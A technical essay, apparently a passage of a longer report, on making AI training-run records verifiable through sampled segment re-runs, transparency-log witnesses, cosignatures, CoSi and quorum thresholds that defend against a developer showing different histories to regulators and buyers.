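Nobody will re-run an entire large training run, so examiners have to sample segments. Suppose a developer faked a tenth of the segments and an examiner checks ten at random. Each check has about a 0.9 probability of missing the fakes, so the probability that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or 35%. Nguyen and colleagues measured miss rates between 31% and 49% in their tests. If the developer faked 30% of the run, the probability of missing the fakes falls to about 3%. To detect 10% fakery at least 95% of the time, an examiner needs to check 29 segments.

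Sampling is much less likely to catch a single bad segment. If a developer plants a hidden weakness in the model during one segment, the examiner can catch it only by drawing that segment, and in SciCheck's tests the chance of that was between 1.5% and 12%. A fake can also pass because the check tolerates random differences. One faked run passed because the examiner drew a segment in which the developer had really computed the first 35 of 50 steps, and the allowed error for that model was large.

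This arithmetic assumes that when the developer committed to the record, it didn't know which ten segments the examiner would pick. If it did, it could compute those ten properly and make up the rest. SciCheck therefore picks the segments using a random value that doesn't exist yet when the developer commits, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain.

If the examiner draws segments after each epoch and the trainer knows there will be ten in total, the trainer can fake everything that remains after the tenth draw. Jin and colleagues similarly warn that if a customer starts checking during training, the cloud company can see when the enclave starts up and work out which blocks the customer tends to skip. They recommend waiting until the run is over, but then the developer has to keep every saved state until the end. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently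 with the same small probability, so that past draws don't help predict future ones. They have not built this, and their experiments drew all the segments in advance and didn't use a real ledger.

None of these precautions work if the developer can show a different root to each examiner. Suppose the regulator and the buyer use the same public random value, and a run has 100 segments of 50 steps. The buyer gets its root before the value appears. The regulator asks for one a month later, when the developer already knows which ten segments the regulator will check. The developer loads the saved weights from the start of each, trains for 50 steps on data without the disputed books, and writes the results into a new record. For the other 90 segments, the developer can record anything, including start and end hashes that match their neighbors, since nobody will re-run them. Once the developer signs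 the new root with an old date, all ten of the regulator's checks pass, after only 500 extra steps of training.

The regulator could instead wait until it has its root and then draw segments in secret. That stops the developer from tailoring the record to the draw, but it only tests the regulator's own copy. If the disputed books came in during the last tenth of the run, the developer can go back to the snapshot from just before that point and retrain from there without them. It then has two real runs with a shared beginning, and it can show one to the regulator and the other to the buyer. Every segment of both will pass. The problem would show only if someone compared the two root hashes, or compared the final weights in the regulator's copy with the model the buyer received.

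A single shared root also makes each examiner's work useful to the others. If the regulator finds a faked segment, the buyer knows that its own record is bad. With separate roots, the developer can repair that segment in the buyer's version. So before anyone draws a segment to check, all the examiners need to hold the same root and evidence from someone other than the developer that it already existed.

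### How often to sign

SciCheck publishes one root per epoch. This schedule doesn't suit large language models, many of which go through most of their data only once, so the first statement would come at the end of training. Their developers have to schedule statements by steps or hours instead.

Mih's draft shows that a developer can add an entry today and give it last week's date, but the entry's place in the log shows that it was added after the last witnessed statement. The developer can therefore backdate an entry undetected by at most the longest gap between statements plus the time the witnesses take to respond. Daily statements and a one-hour response time give the developer up to 25 hours to rewrite or drop an entry, while weekly statements give it more than seven days.

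A promise to sign every day can conflict with a rule to sign only at fixed positions. Suppose the developer may sign only at every hundredth entry, and a hardware failure stops the run at entry 640. The next allowed position, 700, might be days away. The developer can still keep the daily promise by signing its statement for position 600 again with the new time, so that a missing statement always means something is wrong. Mih's rules permit the repeated position because each statement only has to be at least as large as the one before it.

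Each statement is tiny, so cost is no reason to sign rarely. The reason is what each one gives away.

### What outsiders can learn

The size of the log and the timing of the statements can reveal a lot about a training run. Suppose the developer's statements show position 600 at noon on Monday and 640 at noon on Tuesday, and a competitor knows that each entry covers 500 steps. The competitor can work out that the run is completing 20,000 steps a day and, with a decent guess at the batch size, estimate how much data it processes and how many chips it uses. If the position doesn't change for three days, the competitor can tell that the run has stalled. If the developer signs an extra statement at every restart, anyone can count the restarts.

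The developer can hide most of this by adding one entry a day, which holds the root of a smaller tree containing that day's segments and restarts. The position then shows only how many days the run has lasted. SciCheck's per-epoch roots already work in much this way. An examiner who wants a particular segment gets two inclusion proofs, one for the segment in the day's tree and one for the day's entry in the main record. But readers can't establish what happened within a day until the day is over.

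Another option is padding, in which the developer adds dummy entries so that the log grows at a constant rate. Mih allows this but doesn't define a scheme. Any scheme would have to let an examiner open the dummies, because an entry that the developer refuses to open might hold something other than padding.

The name of the record can also reveal information. C2SP requires only that the first line be unique, so a random string would work as well as a product name. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed statements about training data. Its sample statement lists the number of documents, the total number of tokens (word fragments) and the types of license, all in readable text. A developer could reasonably send this to a regulator in private, but publishing it would reveal much of what companies prefer to keep secret. Sharif's text is also an individual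 draft, and it expired on October 2, 2026.

The hash of a guessable entry can also reveal that entry. Inclusion proofs make this worse because each one contains the hash of a neighboring entry. In the toy example, a developer must disclose 45, the hash of the first dataset, to prove that its code and settings are entry one. Anyone who suspects which dataset it was can test the guess by hashing that dataset and comparing the results. Sharif's scheme hashes each document exactly as it is, so publishers could search for their books this way, but they would find a book only if their copy matched the developer's byte for byte.

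To stop others from testing guesses about an entry against its hash, the developer mixes a random number, called a salt, into the entry before hashing it. Xu and colleagues do this with their model's weights. When an auditor needs to see an entry, the developer reveals its salt too. Each entry needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let the auditor test guesses about the other entries.

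Small, predictable entries, such as dataset names and settings, should be salted. The released weights can have a plain hash because nobody can guess billions of numbers, and the buyer needs a plain hash to check that the model it received is the one on file with the regulator. A plain hash of the starting weights is safe unless the developer started from a model that anyone can download. In that case, competitors can use the hash to find out which model it was.

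A salt does not hide an entry's position or timing. It also gives a dishonest developer an excuse not to open an entry, because an entry cannot be opened once its salt is lost. An auditor's rules should treat a lost salt as a failed check.

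## What a witness checks and what its signature means

A witness can supply much of what the examiners lack without seeing the training record. For each record, it stores one position and one root hash. It signs a new statement only if the new root extends the stored one.

### One request, step by step

C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies how a log obtains a witness's signature. The witness's operator first lists the name and public key of every log the witness will serve. Those logs then contact the witness with ordinary web requests.

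Suppose a witness last signed for the developer at position two, when the record held only the code and settings and the first dataset. The root was 67, and the regulator's and buyer's versions still agreed. The developer now wants a signature on the regulator's statement at position six, and sends this:

```
old 2
81
16

lab.example/run-17
6
55

— lab.example/run-17 SpE85wAAAABqHXRA...
```

The first line gives the position that this witness last signed. The next two lines are the consistency proof: the hash covering entries three and four, and the hash covering entries five and six. The developer's signed statement follows the blank line. The witness then runs these checks:

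| Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|
| Is the record's name on the operator's list? | 404 |
| Does the developer's signature verify with a listed key? | 403 |
| Is the old position no larger than the new one? | 400 |
| Is the old position the one this witness last signed? | 409, with the correct position |
| Does the proof connect the stored root to the new root? | 422 |
| If the two positions are equal, are the roots identical? | 409 |

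Without the signature check, a competitor could submit a fake statement for Run 17 at position one million, and the witness would then refuse the developer's real statements. The operator also has to confirm that the listed key belongs to the developer, because a competitor that registered its own key under the developer's name could cause the same refusals.

The request contains the old position but not the old root. The witness takes the root from its own storage, so the developer can't substitute a different one. Here it combines 67 with 81 to get 24, and then 24 with 16 to get 55. That matches the statement, so the witness stores position 6 and root 55, and signs.

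The developer includes the old position to save time. *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a mailing-list thread, compares this with a design in which the log first fetches each witness's latest state and then sends the new statement in a second request. A log that tracks each witness's position needs only one request. If it loses track, it can send zero, and the witness replies with the correct position.

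The witness never receives an entry, but it can sometimes test guesses about an entry's contents if the developer didn't salt it. For example, a proof from position three to position four contains 80 and 7, the hashes of the second dataset and the first weight snapshot. If the developer signs only at every hundredth entry, each hash in a proof covers at least four entries, which makes guessing much harder.

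### The buyer's version arrives

The developer next submits the buyer's statement, which has root 3 at position six. If the developer gives the old position as six, the witness refuses because the positions match but the roots, 3 and 55, differ. If the developer gives the old position as two, it can send a valid proof, since 84 and 16 connect 67 to 3. The witness would have accepted that proof before it signed the regulator's version, but now it refuses and returns its last position, six.

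The developer could also add two entries to the buyer's version and submit it at position eight. If the new entries hash to 20 and 50, the buyer's root is 56. The proof from six to eight has three hashes: 16 for entries five and six, 19 for entries seven and eight, and one for the first four entries. If the developer sends the buyer's hash for the first four entries, 39, the old root comes out as 3 instead of the 55 the witness has. If the developer sends the regulator's hash, 24, the old root is correct, but the new root comes out as 11 instead of the 56 in the statement. With a real hash function, the developer can't feasibly find hashes that pass both tests.

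If the developer had submitted the buyer's version first, the witness would have signed that one and refused the regulator's. The witness cannot tell which version is accurate, so the developer can send the regulator's version to some of the seven witnesses and the buyer's version to the others, and each will sign honestly. This is why a reader needs several signatures. A witness that refuses a version still has the developer's signed statement, which the protocol allows it to keep as possible proof of misbehavior.

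### Saving before answering

The witness must store the new position and root before it sends its signature. Otherwise it could sign the regulator's statement, lose power, and restart with position two and root 67 still in storage. The developer could then submit the buyer's version from position two with a valid proof and get a second signature from the same honest witness.

Two requests that arrive together can cause similar trouble. Suppose the developer submits the regulator's version at position four and again at position six, and both pass the witness's check against position two. The witness stores position six and signs it, then finishes the slower request, overwrites position six with position four, and signs that too. Its stored position no longer covers entries five and six, so the developer can replace them and get a signature on the replacement. Worse, the regulator's and buyer's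 statements could both pass if they are checked at the same moment.

The protocol prevents this by requiring the witness to compare the old position and store the new one as a single step that no other request can interrupt. The slower request then fails because the stored position has already changed. Database transactions can provide this guarantee. *siglog*, a software library with a witness component, uses a transaction when it creates the first entry for a new log, and checks again inside the transaction that no other request has created that entry.

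### What the signature asserts

Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that signs asserts that, at the stated time, the given root belongs to the largest consistent version it has seen of the named record. The time comes from the witness's own clock, which helps against the backdating trick from the previous section. The developer can choose the date on its own signature, but an honest witness will add the real one.

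Witnesses already do this for other logs. The documentation for *Witness* (2025), a program that several existing witnesses run, includes a statement from Google's log of Pixel phone software at 611 entries, signed by two hardware witnesses, small-breeze and autumn-wood. The timestamps in their signatures are 00:03:56 and 00:03:49 UTC on February 5, 2025, seven seconds apart.

A witness's signature doesn't certify the content of the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a firmware log, where witnesses can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. In a training record, a witness would also sign for an entry that omits the disputed books. Nor can a witness confirm what the developer showed to others. Treitz's *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) makes this point about website certificate logs, where each party's append-only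 check compares the log only with what that party saw earlier.

The witness's signature also doesn't cover any extra lines the developer adds below the root hash. A witness may assert more, such as that it has kept a full copy of the log, but its operator has to tell readers separately what its key means. An auditor that re-ran some segments could use one key for ordinary witnessing and another to assert that it also checked the work.

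C2SP's format includes the record's name in the signed text, so a developer can't present a signature for one run as a signature for another. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which the signature covers only the root and the size. If a witness used that format with one key for many training runs, the developer could register the buyer's version as Run 18, get it signed, and show the buyer the same signature under the name Run 17. The 2026 procedure also requires each new statement to be larger than the last, so a developer whose run had stalled couldn't get a fresh signature. C2SP allows a repeat at the same size as long as the root is the same.

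### The log or the witness?

People who build these systems have disagreed about what a single signature means. In November 2022, Möller raised the question in *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that designs public logs of signed checksums. A reader usually sees one signed statement, without the ones before it. If the witness had never signed for that log before, its signature isn't evidence of anything the log did earlier. Möller concluded that an isolated signature makes no claim about the log, only that the witness now has what it needs to notice a later contradiction.

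Dahlberg disagreed, arguing that the signature does make a claim about the log, namely that it has only grown, as far as this witness can tell. The claim is trivial the first time a witness signs, but after that the witness must have seen a valid consistency proof. Dahlberg accepted that the signature doesn't rule out a split view, because it shows only that nobody has presented one to this witness. Readers should look for signatures from several independent witnesses.

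Möller replied that a claim about the log requires two signatures from the same witness. If a witness signed at positions 600 and 700, the first 600 entries must still be there at 700, because the witness checked a proof linking the two positions, perhaps in several steps. A reader with only one signature has to assume that it was the witness's first.

After Sigsum added timestamps, Möller interpreted the signature as three claims: the witness saw the log publish this tree, this tree was the latest the witness had seen at that time, and it contains every entry the witness has signed for in that log. In this interpretation, consistency proofs are just an efficient way for the witness to back up the last claim.

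C2SP's definition is closer to Möller's reading, since it describes what the witness has observed. Dahlberg's reading works for a reader who knows that the witness has followed the log for some time. Neither thinks that one signature rules out a split view, so for most purposes the choice between the readings makes little difference.

The difference between the two readings matters for training records because they treat the past differently. Möller argues that a log's history is not very interesting to someone deciding whether to accept a software update, who mainly wants to know that the log has published the item in a way that is hard to undo. But the purpose of a training record is to show the history. A developer could finish its run, write a tidy record afterwards, and ask for a single signature at the final position. That signature would look the same as the last one from a witness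 that had followed the run every day.

A regulator should therefore ask for the whole series of cosigned statements, with a consistency proof between each one and the next. The developer has to save these as it goes, because the protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest statement.

Möller also pointed out that the reader of a log and the person who monitors it need to share witnesses. If they share none, the log can show each of them a different tree without anyone noticing. The regulator and the buyer need to share witnesses for the same reason.

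Möller suggested making a split harder by having the log commit to a statement before its operator knows which witness is requesting it. An early version of Sigsum had witnesses poll the log, which would at least let a witness make requests anonymously. Under the C2SP protocol the log contacts the witness, so the developer always knows which witness it is contacting and can choose which version to show it. This protocol needs only one request per witness, which is faster, but it loses the protection that anonymous polling could give.

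### First contact

When a witness has never signed for a record, the developer gives the old position as zero and sends no proof. The witness accepts whatever position and root it receives, which engineers call trust on first use. If the witness first signs at position 600, the developer could have rewritten the first 600 entries any number of times beforehand.

The developer can ask all seven witnesses to sign at position one, when the record contains only its opening entry. A reader can then ask for that statement and compare its timestamps with the claimed start of the run. This prevents the developer from writing the whole record at the end, but it doesn't prove that the developer hadn't already trained the model in secret.

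The same weakness returns when a new witness joins mid-run, because the developer could show it the buyer's version at position 600. To avoid this, the new witness's operator could start it from a statement that existing witnesses have already signed. This precaution would go beyond the protocol, which makes a witness ignore signatures from keys it doesn't know.

Adding a log to a witness can be very easy. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that takes its logs from shared lists and updates them every 15 minutes. That suits public logs, whose contents anyone can inspect. For training runs, it would let a company easily register the buyer's version under a second name, so witnesses would probably want to admit only runs that appear in the company's master record.

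### A witness that loses its state

If a witness's disk fails and its operator starts again with an empty database, the witness treats every log as new. *siglog*, for example, gives any log without stored state a size of zero and the root hash of an empty tree. If the witness had already signed the regulator's version of a developer's history, the developer could then submit the buyer's version with the old position given as zero. The witness would sign this conflicting history even though its operator is honest.

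Restoring a backup is better but doesn't solve the problem. If the backup dates from position 500 and the witness had signed up to 600, the developer can rewrite the last hundred entries.

The developer may also learn of the loss before anyone else. It can send the regulator's statement at position 600 with a deliberately wrong old position, say 599. A witness with its records intact replies that its last position was 600, while one that has lost them replies zero. The developer risks nothing, because the witness had already signed that statement. The witness checks only that the statement carries the developer's signature, not who sent it, so a regulator that holds a signed statement can run the same test and would see the reported position fall.

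The protocol has no recovery procedure. The operator's safest option is probably to replace the old key with a new one, so that readers treat the restarted witness as a new witness. A less drastic option is to collect the latest cosigned statements from the other witnesses before signing anything.

Better equipment makes a loss less likely. The ArmoredWitness, the kind of device that signed the Pixel statement, runs the witness software on dedicated hardware that custodians can install and check. According to transparency.dev's count, 15 were in use.

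### CoSi: thousands of witnesses, one signature

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes far larger groups of witnesses. For example, the operators of more than 1,000 top-level internet domains could all witness changes to the root of the domain name system. The paper's protocol, CoSi, combines the witnesses' signatures into one that is about as short as an individual signature.

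The record keeper, which they call the leader, arranges the witnesses in a tree with itself at the top. Each witness talks only to its parent and children. The leader can rearrange the tree at any time, since its shape affects only speed. A signing round has four phases:

1. The leader announces the round, and the message passes down the tree.
2. Each witness picks a random secret and computes a public value from it. The values travel up, and each witness combines its own with those of its children.
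3. The leader hashes the combined value together with the statement. The result, called the challenge, passes down the tree.
4. Each witness computes a response from the challenge, its random secret and its private key. The responses travel up, and the witnesses add them together on the way.

The arithmetic works because multiplying the public values adds the secrets behind them. A toy example with two witnesses uses remainders after division by 23. Each witness raises 2 to the power of its private key and publishes the remainder as its public key. Private keys 3 and 5 give public keys 8 and 9, since 2^5 = 32 leaves 9. The combined public key is 3, the remainder of their product, 72.

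To sign a statement, the witnesses pick random secrets 4 and 2 and send up 2^4 = 16 and 2^2 = 4. The product is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 23. Suppose the leader hashes 18 with the statement and gets the challenge 6. Each witness subtracts 6 times its private key from its random secret and takes the remainder after division by 11. The results are 8 and 5. Their sum is 13, which leaves 2 after division by 11, so the collective signature is the pair (6, 2). To check it, a reader computes 2^2 × 3^6 = 2,916, which leaves 18 after division by 23, then hashes 18 with the statement and confirms that the result is 6. The reader needs only the combined key, 3, however many witnesses took part.

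Combining keys this way allows fraud. Suppose one witness sees that the other's public key is 9 and publishes 6 as its own. The combined key is then 54, which leaves 8 when divided by 23, and the cheater knows that the private key for 8 is 3. It can sign alone and appear to be two witnesses. Syta and colleagues therefore require every witness to prove that it knows the private key behind its public one.

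If a witness is offline, the leader leaves it out and notes its absence in the signature. The reader then multiplies only the keys of the witnesses that took part, and can decide whether enough of them signed.

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on 32 machines, each running up to 1,058 witness programs, and added a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between witnesses to imitate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly more than two seconds on average and always less than three. Running so many programs on each machine slowed signing, so separate servers might well be faster. Collecting individual signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a method in which the signers share one secret key did so beyond about 32. They also added CoSi to Google's certificate log software, which took 315 lines of changes and less than a week of one person's work.

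A CoSi signature is under 100 bytes when nearly every witness signs. At worst it is about 64 bytes plus one bit per witness. The table compares that worst case with separate signatures, leaving out names and timestamps:

| Witnesses | CoSi | Separate Ed25519 signatures | Separate ML-DSA-44 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 bytes | 448 bytes | 16,940 bytes |
| 8,192 | 1,088 bytes | 524 kilobytes | 19.8 megabytes |

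CoSi's witnesses can also do more than compare histories. Syta and colleagues suggest that a witness might rebuild a software update from its source code. Because that can take hours, they propose two collective signatures, one for having seen the statement and one for having validated it. A witness that runs out of time gives only the first. An auditor's second key for re-run training segments would work in the same way.

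### Why today's witnesses sign separately

In the C2SP protocol, each witness returns its own signature, without the tree that CoSi uses. This is the better choice for a handful of witnesses, such as seven. In the CoSi experiments, individual signatures were faster than CoSi in small groups. Each CoSi round needs two trips through the tree, and in the basic version the leader must start again if a witness drops out halfway. With separate signatures, a slow witness delays only its own signature, and each witness can add the time from its own clock.

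Separate signatures also make it easier to switch to a different type of signature. CoSi and Ed25519 both depend on the difficulty of working out a private key from its public key. In the toy example, that means finding the private key 3 from the public key 8. A large quantum computer could do this for real keys. Someone in the 2030s could then forge a witness's signature on a false history and date it 2026. The timestamp would be no protection because the forger would write it too.

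This is why C2SP recommends ML-DSA-44 for witnesses too. Its designers chose that variant for a margin beyond the usual 128-bit security level. Unlike the Ed25519 format, the new format includes the witness's name in the signed text. It also lets a signer cover a section of a log as well as the whole. A developer with an older record could ask its witnesses to sign the final position again with new keys. The new signatures would also protect every earlier entry, but only from the date the witnesses made them.

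These signatures are large. Five of them take up 12,100 bytes, which is trivial in a file for a regulator but a burden for a web browser that checks signatures on every connection. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for website certificates, lets up-to-date browsers skip the signatures for older certificates. A buyer of a model could similarly save space by checking the witnesses' signatures on a root once and relying on inclusion proofs after that.

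## Quorum certificates and how to set the threshold

A quorum certificate is a checkpoint statement with valid cosignatures from enough distinct witnesses to meet the reader's trust policy, for example at least five from a list of seven. To check a certificate, the reader verifies the developer's signature and counts the witnesses on its list whose cosignatures are valid, ignoring any others.

Software checking a quorum certificate must count witnesses, not signatures. A witness switching to quantum-resistant signatures may sign each statement twice, once with its old key and once with its new one. Counting signatures would count that organization twice, so the policy should list both keys under the same witness.

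Witnesses can also sign at different positions. Suppose three witnesses signed a developer's statement at position 600, while two others were offline that day and next signed at 640. A consistency proof from 600 to 640 shows that the other two signed for the same first 600 entries, so the reader can count all five toward the statement at 600. The IETF draft for Merkle Tree Certificates lets browsers combine signatures this way when they load trusted hashes in advance.

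### From consensus to witnesses

The term "quorum certificate" comes from research on groups of computers that have to agree even though some of them misbehave. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes an algorithm, PBFT, for keeping copies of a service on several machines when attacks or software errors make some of them behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending different answers to different people. Researchers call such machines Byzantine. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) groups PBFT with two other algorithms that blockchains use, HotStuff and Tendermint. In all three, a group of 3*f* + 1 members can include up to *f* Byzantine ones, and a block of transactions becomes final when 2*f* + 1 distinct members have signed it. Those signatures are the block's quorum certificate.

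*MonadBFT* (Jalalzai, Babel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a protocol from the HotStuff family uses these certificates. Members take turns as leader. The current leader proposes a block, and the other members check it and send their votes to the next leader. Once the next leader has votes from more than two-thirds of the members, it combines them into a quorum certificate and includes that in its own proposal. The certificate shows everyone that the group has settled one step and can start the next.

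The developer alone decides what goes into the training record and in what order. Witnesses don't propose anything or vote on the order, and they don't need to see each other's signatures. Requiring a quorum of witnesses only makes it hard for two conflicting histories to both get enough signatures.

This means witnesses need few resources to run, but they have no way to recover from a disagreement. Witnesses that have signed different versions of a training record will each keep refusing the other's version. In MonadBFT, by contrast, members that wait too long for a leader send each other timeout messages. When more than two-thirds have done so, the group moves on to the next leader, who usually proposes the unfinished block again.

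### Why two quorums must overlap

Suppose the policy requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. Any two certificates together contain at least 2*k* signatures, but there are only *n* witnesses, so at least 2*k* − *n* of them must have signed both. If the policy requires five of seven, at least three witnesses must have signed both.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting statements, even at different positions, because everything it signs extends what it signed before. If the two certificates conflict, every witness in the overlap must therefore have broken the rules. With *f* dishonest witnesses, a split fails whenever

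2*k* − *n* > *f*.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. If *f* witnesses are silent, the developer can still get a certificate only if

*k* ≤ *n* − *f*.

The first condition requires 2*k* > *n* + *f*, and the second requires 2*k* ≤ 2*n* − 2*f*. Both can hold only if *n* + *f* < 2*n* − 2*f*, which simplifies to *n* > 3*f*. Whenever that is true, *k* = *n* − *f* satisfies both. A group needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one bad witness, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three.

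Suppose the developer has two versions of Run 17, one with root 55 for the regulator and one with root 3 for the buyer, and witnesses 6 and 7 are dishonest and will sign anything. The developer sends the regulator's version to witnesses 1, 2 and 3 and the buyer's version to witnesses 4 and 5. The regulator's statement gets five signatures, but the buyer's gets only four, because witnesses 1, 2 and 3 have already signed for root 55 and refuse to sign for root 3. If witness 5 is dishonest too, the developer can send each version to two of the four honest witnesses. The three dishonest witnesses sign both, so each statement gets five signatures.

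The reader can choose a different number from the same seven witnesses:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must have signed both versions | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Silent witnesses it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each extra required signature lets the system tolerate two more dishonest witnesses but one fewer silent witness. Requiring all seven signatures gives very strong protection against a split, but any single witness could then stop the record by going offline or by refusing to sign until the developer does it a favor.

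Two readers with the same list can also choose different thresholds. If the regulator requires six signatures and the buyer four, at least 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 witnesses must have signed both versions, the same as when each requires five. The regulator's higher threshold therefore makes up for the buyer's lower one, but it doesn't protect two buyers with low thresholds from each other. Avarikioti and colleagues mention earlier consensus designs in which clients that want more safety similarly wait for larger quorums, accepting that this may take longer.

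A training record can probably tolerate delay better than a website can. A regulator could accept five signatures on each daily statement and require six on the final one, which commits to the released weights. If a witness is down when the final statement is issued, the regulator can wait for it to come back online.

### Why a majority is not enough

If each witness signed only one version of a training history, a majority threshold would prevent two conflicting versions from both being certified. But a dishonest witness can sign both. With a threshold of four out of seven, two quorums may share only one witness. If that witness is dishonest, the six honest witnesses can split three and three, which gives each version four signatures.

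Adding witnesses doesn't help if the policy stays at a bare majority. With 101 witnesses and a threshold of 51, one dishonest witness can still get two conflicting histories certified by signing both, because the 100 honest ones can split evenly between them. A threshold of 68 would prevent this with up to 34 dishonest witnesses, and would still allow certificates to be issued with up to 33 silent ones.

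Raising the threshold from four of seven witnesses to five makes a split much less likely, even when misbehavior is rare. Suppose each witness has an independent 5% chance of being willing to sign both versions. Under four-of-seven, a split needs at least one such witness, and the chance of that is about 30%. Under five-of-seven, it needs at least three, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. The chance is only this low if the witnesses fail independently, which is hard to ensure.

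### Möller's table

Möller worked through this question on the Sigsum mailing list, starting from the number of honest witnesses, *m*. The attacker's best plan is to split the honest witnesses as evenly as possible between the two versions and get all the dishonest ones to sign both. With *n* witnesses in total, the version with fewer signatures has *n* − ⌈*m*/2⌉ of them, where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is half of *m*, rounded up. The attack fails if the threshold *k* is larger than that.

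Möller then asked when *k* honest witnesses are enough on their own, both to keep the log running and to prevent a split. Setting *m* equal to *k* gives *k* > 2*n*/3, so the smallest safe threshold is two-thirds of *n*, rounded down, plus one. The first two columns of the table below are Möller's, and the other two follow from the rules above.

| Witnesses | Smallest threshold | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Silent witnesses it withstands |
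|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

With three or fewer witnesses, the policy requires all of them to cosign, so the developer can't get a certificate while any witness is down. Möller points out that at least four witnesses are needed to tolerate an outage.

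Möller's example of a mistake is a five-of-eight threshold. Five honest witnesses are not enough to make it safe, though a reader might assume so because the policy asks for five signatures. The three dishonest witnesses can sign both versions while the honest ones split three to two, so the versions get six and five signatures and both pass. With six honest witnesses, each version can still get five signatures. With seven, one version gets at most four, so the split fails. Five-of-eight therefore tolerates one dishonest witness, while five-of-seven tolerates two.

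A regulator could easily make this mistake. It might start with five-of-seven, then accept an eighth witness because a respected university offers to run one, and leave the threshold at five. This weakens the policy even if the university is honest, because the developer has one more place to get a signature. The regulator should raise the threshold to six, which withstands three dishonest witnesses and still allows two to be silent.

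Möller's table is slightly stricter than the rule *n* > 3*f* requires. With nine witnesses, six signatures are enough to withstand two dishonest witnesses and three silent ones. The table requires seven because six would fail if three witnesses were dishonest. The six honest witnesses could split evenly between two versions, and the dishonest ones could sign both, giving each version six signatures. Readers confident that no more than two witnesses will misbehave can use six, but seven seems sensible for a record that people may consult for many years.

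### Who counts as dishonest

The rules count any witness that might sign both versions, whatever the reason. This includes a witness with a stolen signing key and one that has lost its stored state, even if its operator is honest.

A witness might also sign conflicting histories for money. Avarikioti and colleagues study blockchains in which every member is either malicious or out for profit, so an attacker can buy the signatures it needs. They cite an earlier proof that, without honest members, a client that looks only at the certificates it receives can't be safe, for the same reason that a lone reader can't detect a split. In their solution, a client forwards every certificate to independent servers, waits twice the longest message delay, and accepts the certificate only if no conflicting one turns up. This works however the signers behave, as long as one of the servers is honest and always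 online. A regulator and a buyer that rely only on the certificates they receive don't have this protection.

Blockchain members lock up money and forfeit it if they sign conflicting blocks, but witnesses for public logs make no such deposit. A witness for training records would risk only its reputation and perhaps a contract, so a developer facing a large copyright claim might be able to bribe a few witnesses.

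An attacker can also collect keys over time. Avarikioti and colleagues describe how, in blockchains whose membership changes, former members who have withdrawn their money can sign a competing history without losing anything. A client that joins later can't tell which history is right from the signatures alone, so real systems give newcomers a recent checkpoint to start from. Training records have a similar problem. If a court examines Run 17 in 2032, some of its 2026 witnesses may have closed, and anyone who holds five of the old keys can sign a new history and date it 2026. Witnesses should therefore destroy their signing keys when they retire, and the regulator should keep its own copy of each certificate from the time it first receives it.

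### When readers accept different witnesses

All of this assumes that the regulator and the buyer have the same list of witnesses, an assumption that is explicit in Möller's analysis. Suppose instead that the regulator accepts witnesses 1 to 7, the buyer accepts witnesses 5 to 11, and each requires five signatures. The developer sends the regulator's version to witnesses 1 to 5 and the buyer's version to witnesses 6 to 10. Each version then has five valid signatures from witnesses that its reader trusts. No witness signed both versions, so none did anything wrong, but the developer has still shown the regulator and the buyer conflicting histories.

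The counting argument still works if *n* is the number of witnesses on either list. Two certificates with thresholds *k*₁ and *k*₂ must share at least *k*₁ + *k*₂ − *n* witnesses. Here that is 5 + 5 − 11 = −1, so they need not share any. With seven witnesses on each list and a threshold of five, the result depends on how many witnesses the lists have in common:

| Witnesses on both lists | Witnesses in total | Witnesses that must have signed both versions | What the developer needs for a split |
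|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 | Three dishonest witnesses |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | Two dishonest witnesses |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | One dishonest witness |
| 4 or fewer | 10 or more | 0 | No dishonest witnesses |

Even four shared witnesses, more than half of each list, give no protection. Lists could easily differ this much, since a European regulator might prefer witnesses in Europe and an American customer might prefer American ones. Each list could be excellent, and each reader would feel safe. The developer would also know both lists, because it has to know which signatures each reader wants.

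Raising the thresholds helps only a little. With the lists 1–7 and 5–11 and a threshold of six each, the certificates must share at least one witness, but they may share only one, so a single dishonest witness could still allow a split. Requiring all seven signatures on each list restores the overlap of three, but neither reader can then tolerate a silent witness on their list.

A common core is a better solution. Every reader requires five signatures from witnesses 1 to 7, and the buyer can also require signatures from other witnesses it prefers, such as two from witnesses 8 to 11. The extra signatures can't weaken the core, because any two certificates must still share at least three of its seven members. I recommend this for training records based on the arithmetic, but no existing policy for them could serve as a model.

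The same table applies while readers update their lists. Suppose witness 8 replaces witness 1, and the regulator updates its policy in March while the buyer waits until June. For three months they have six witnesses in common, and a split needs two dishonest witnesses instead of three. If four witnesses changed at once, the developer could split the two readers with no dishonest witness at all. Operators should therefore replace witnesses one at a time and give readers enough time to update their lists before the next change.

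### When honest witnesses get stuck

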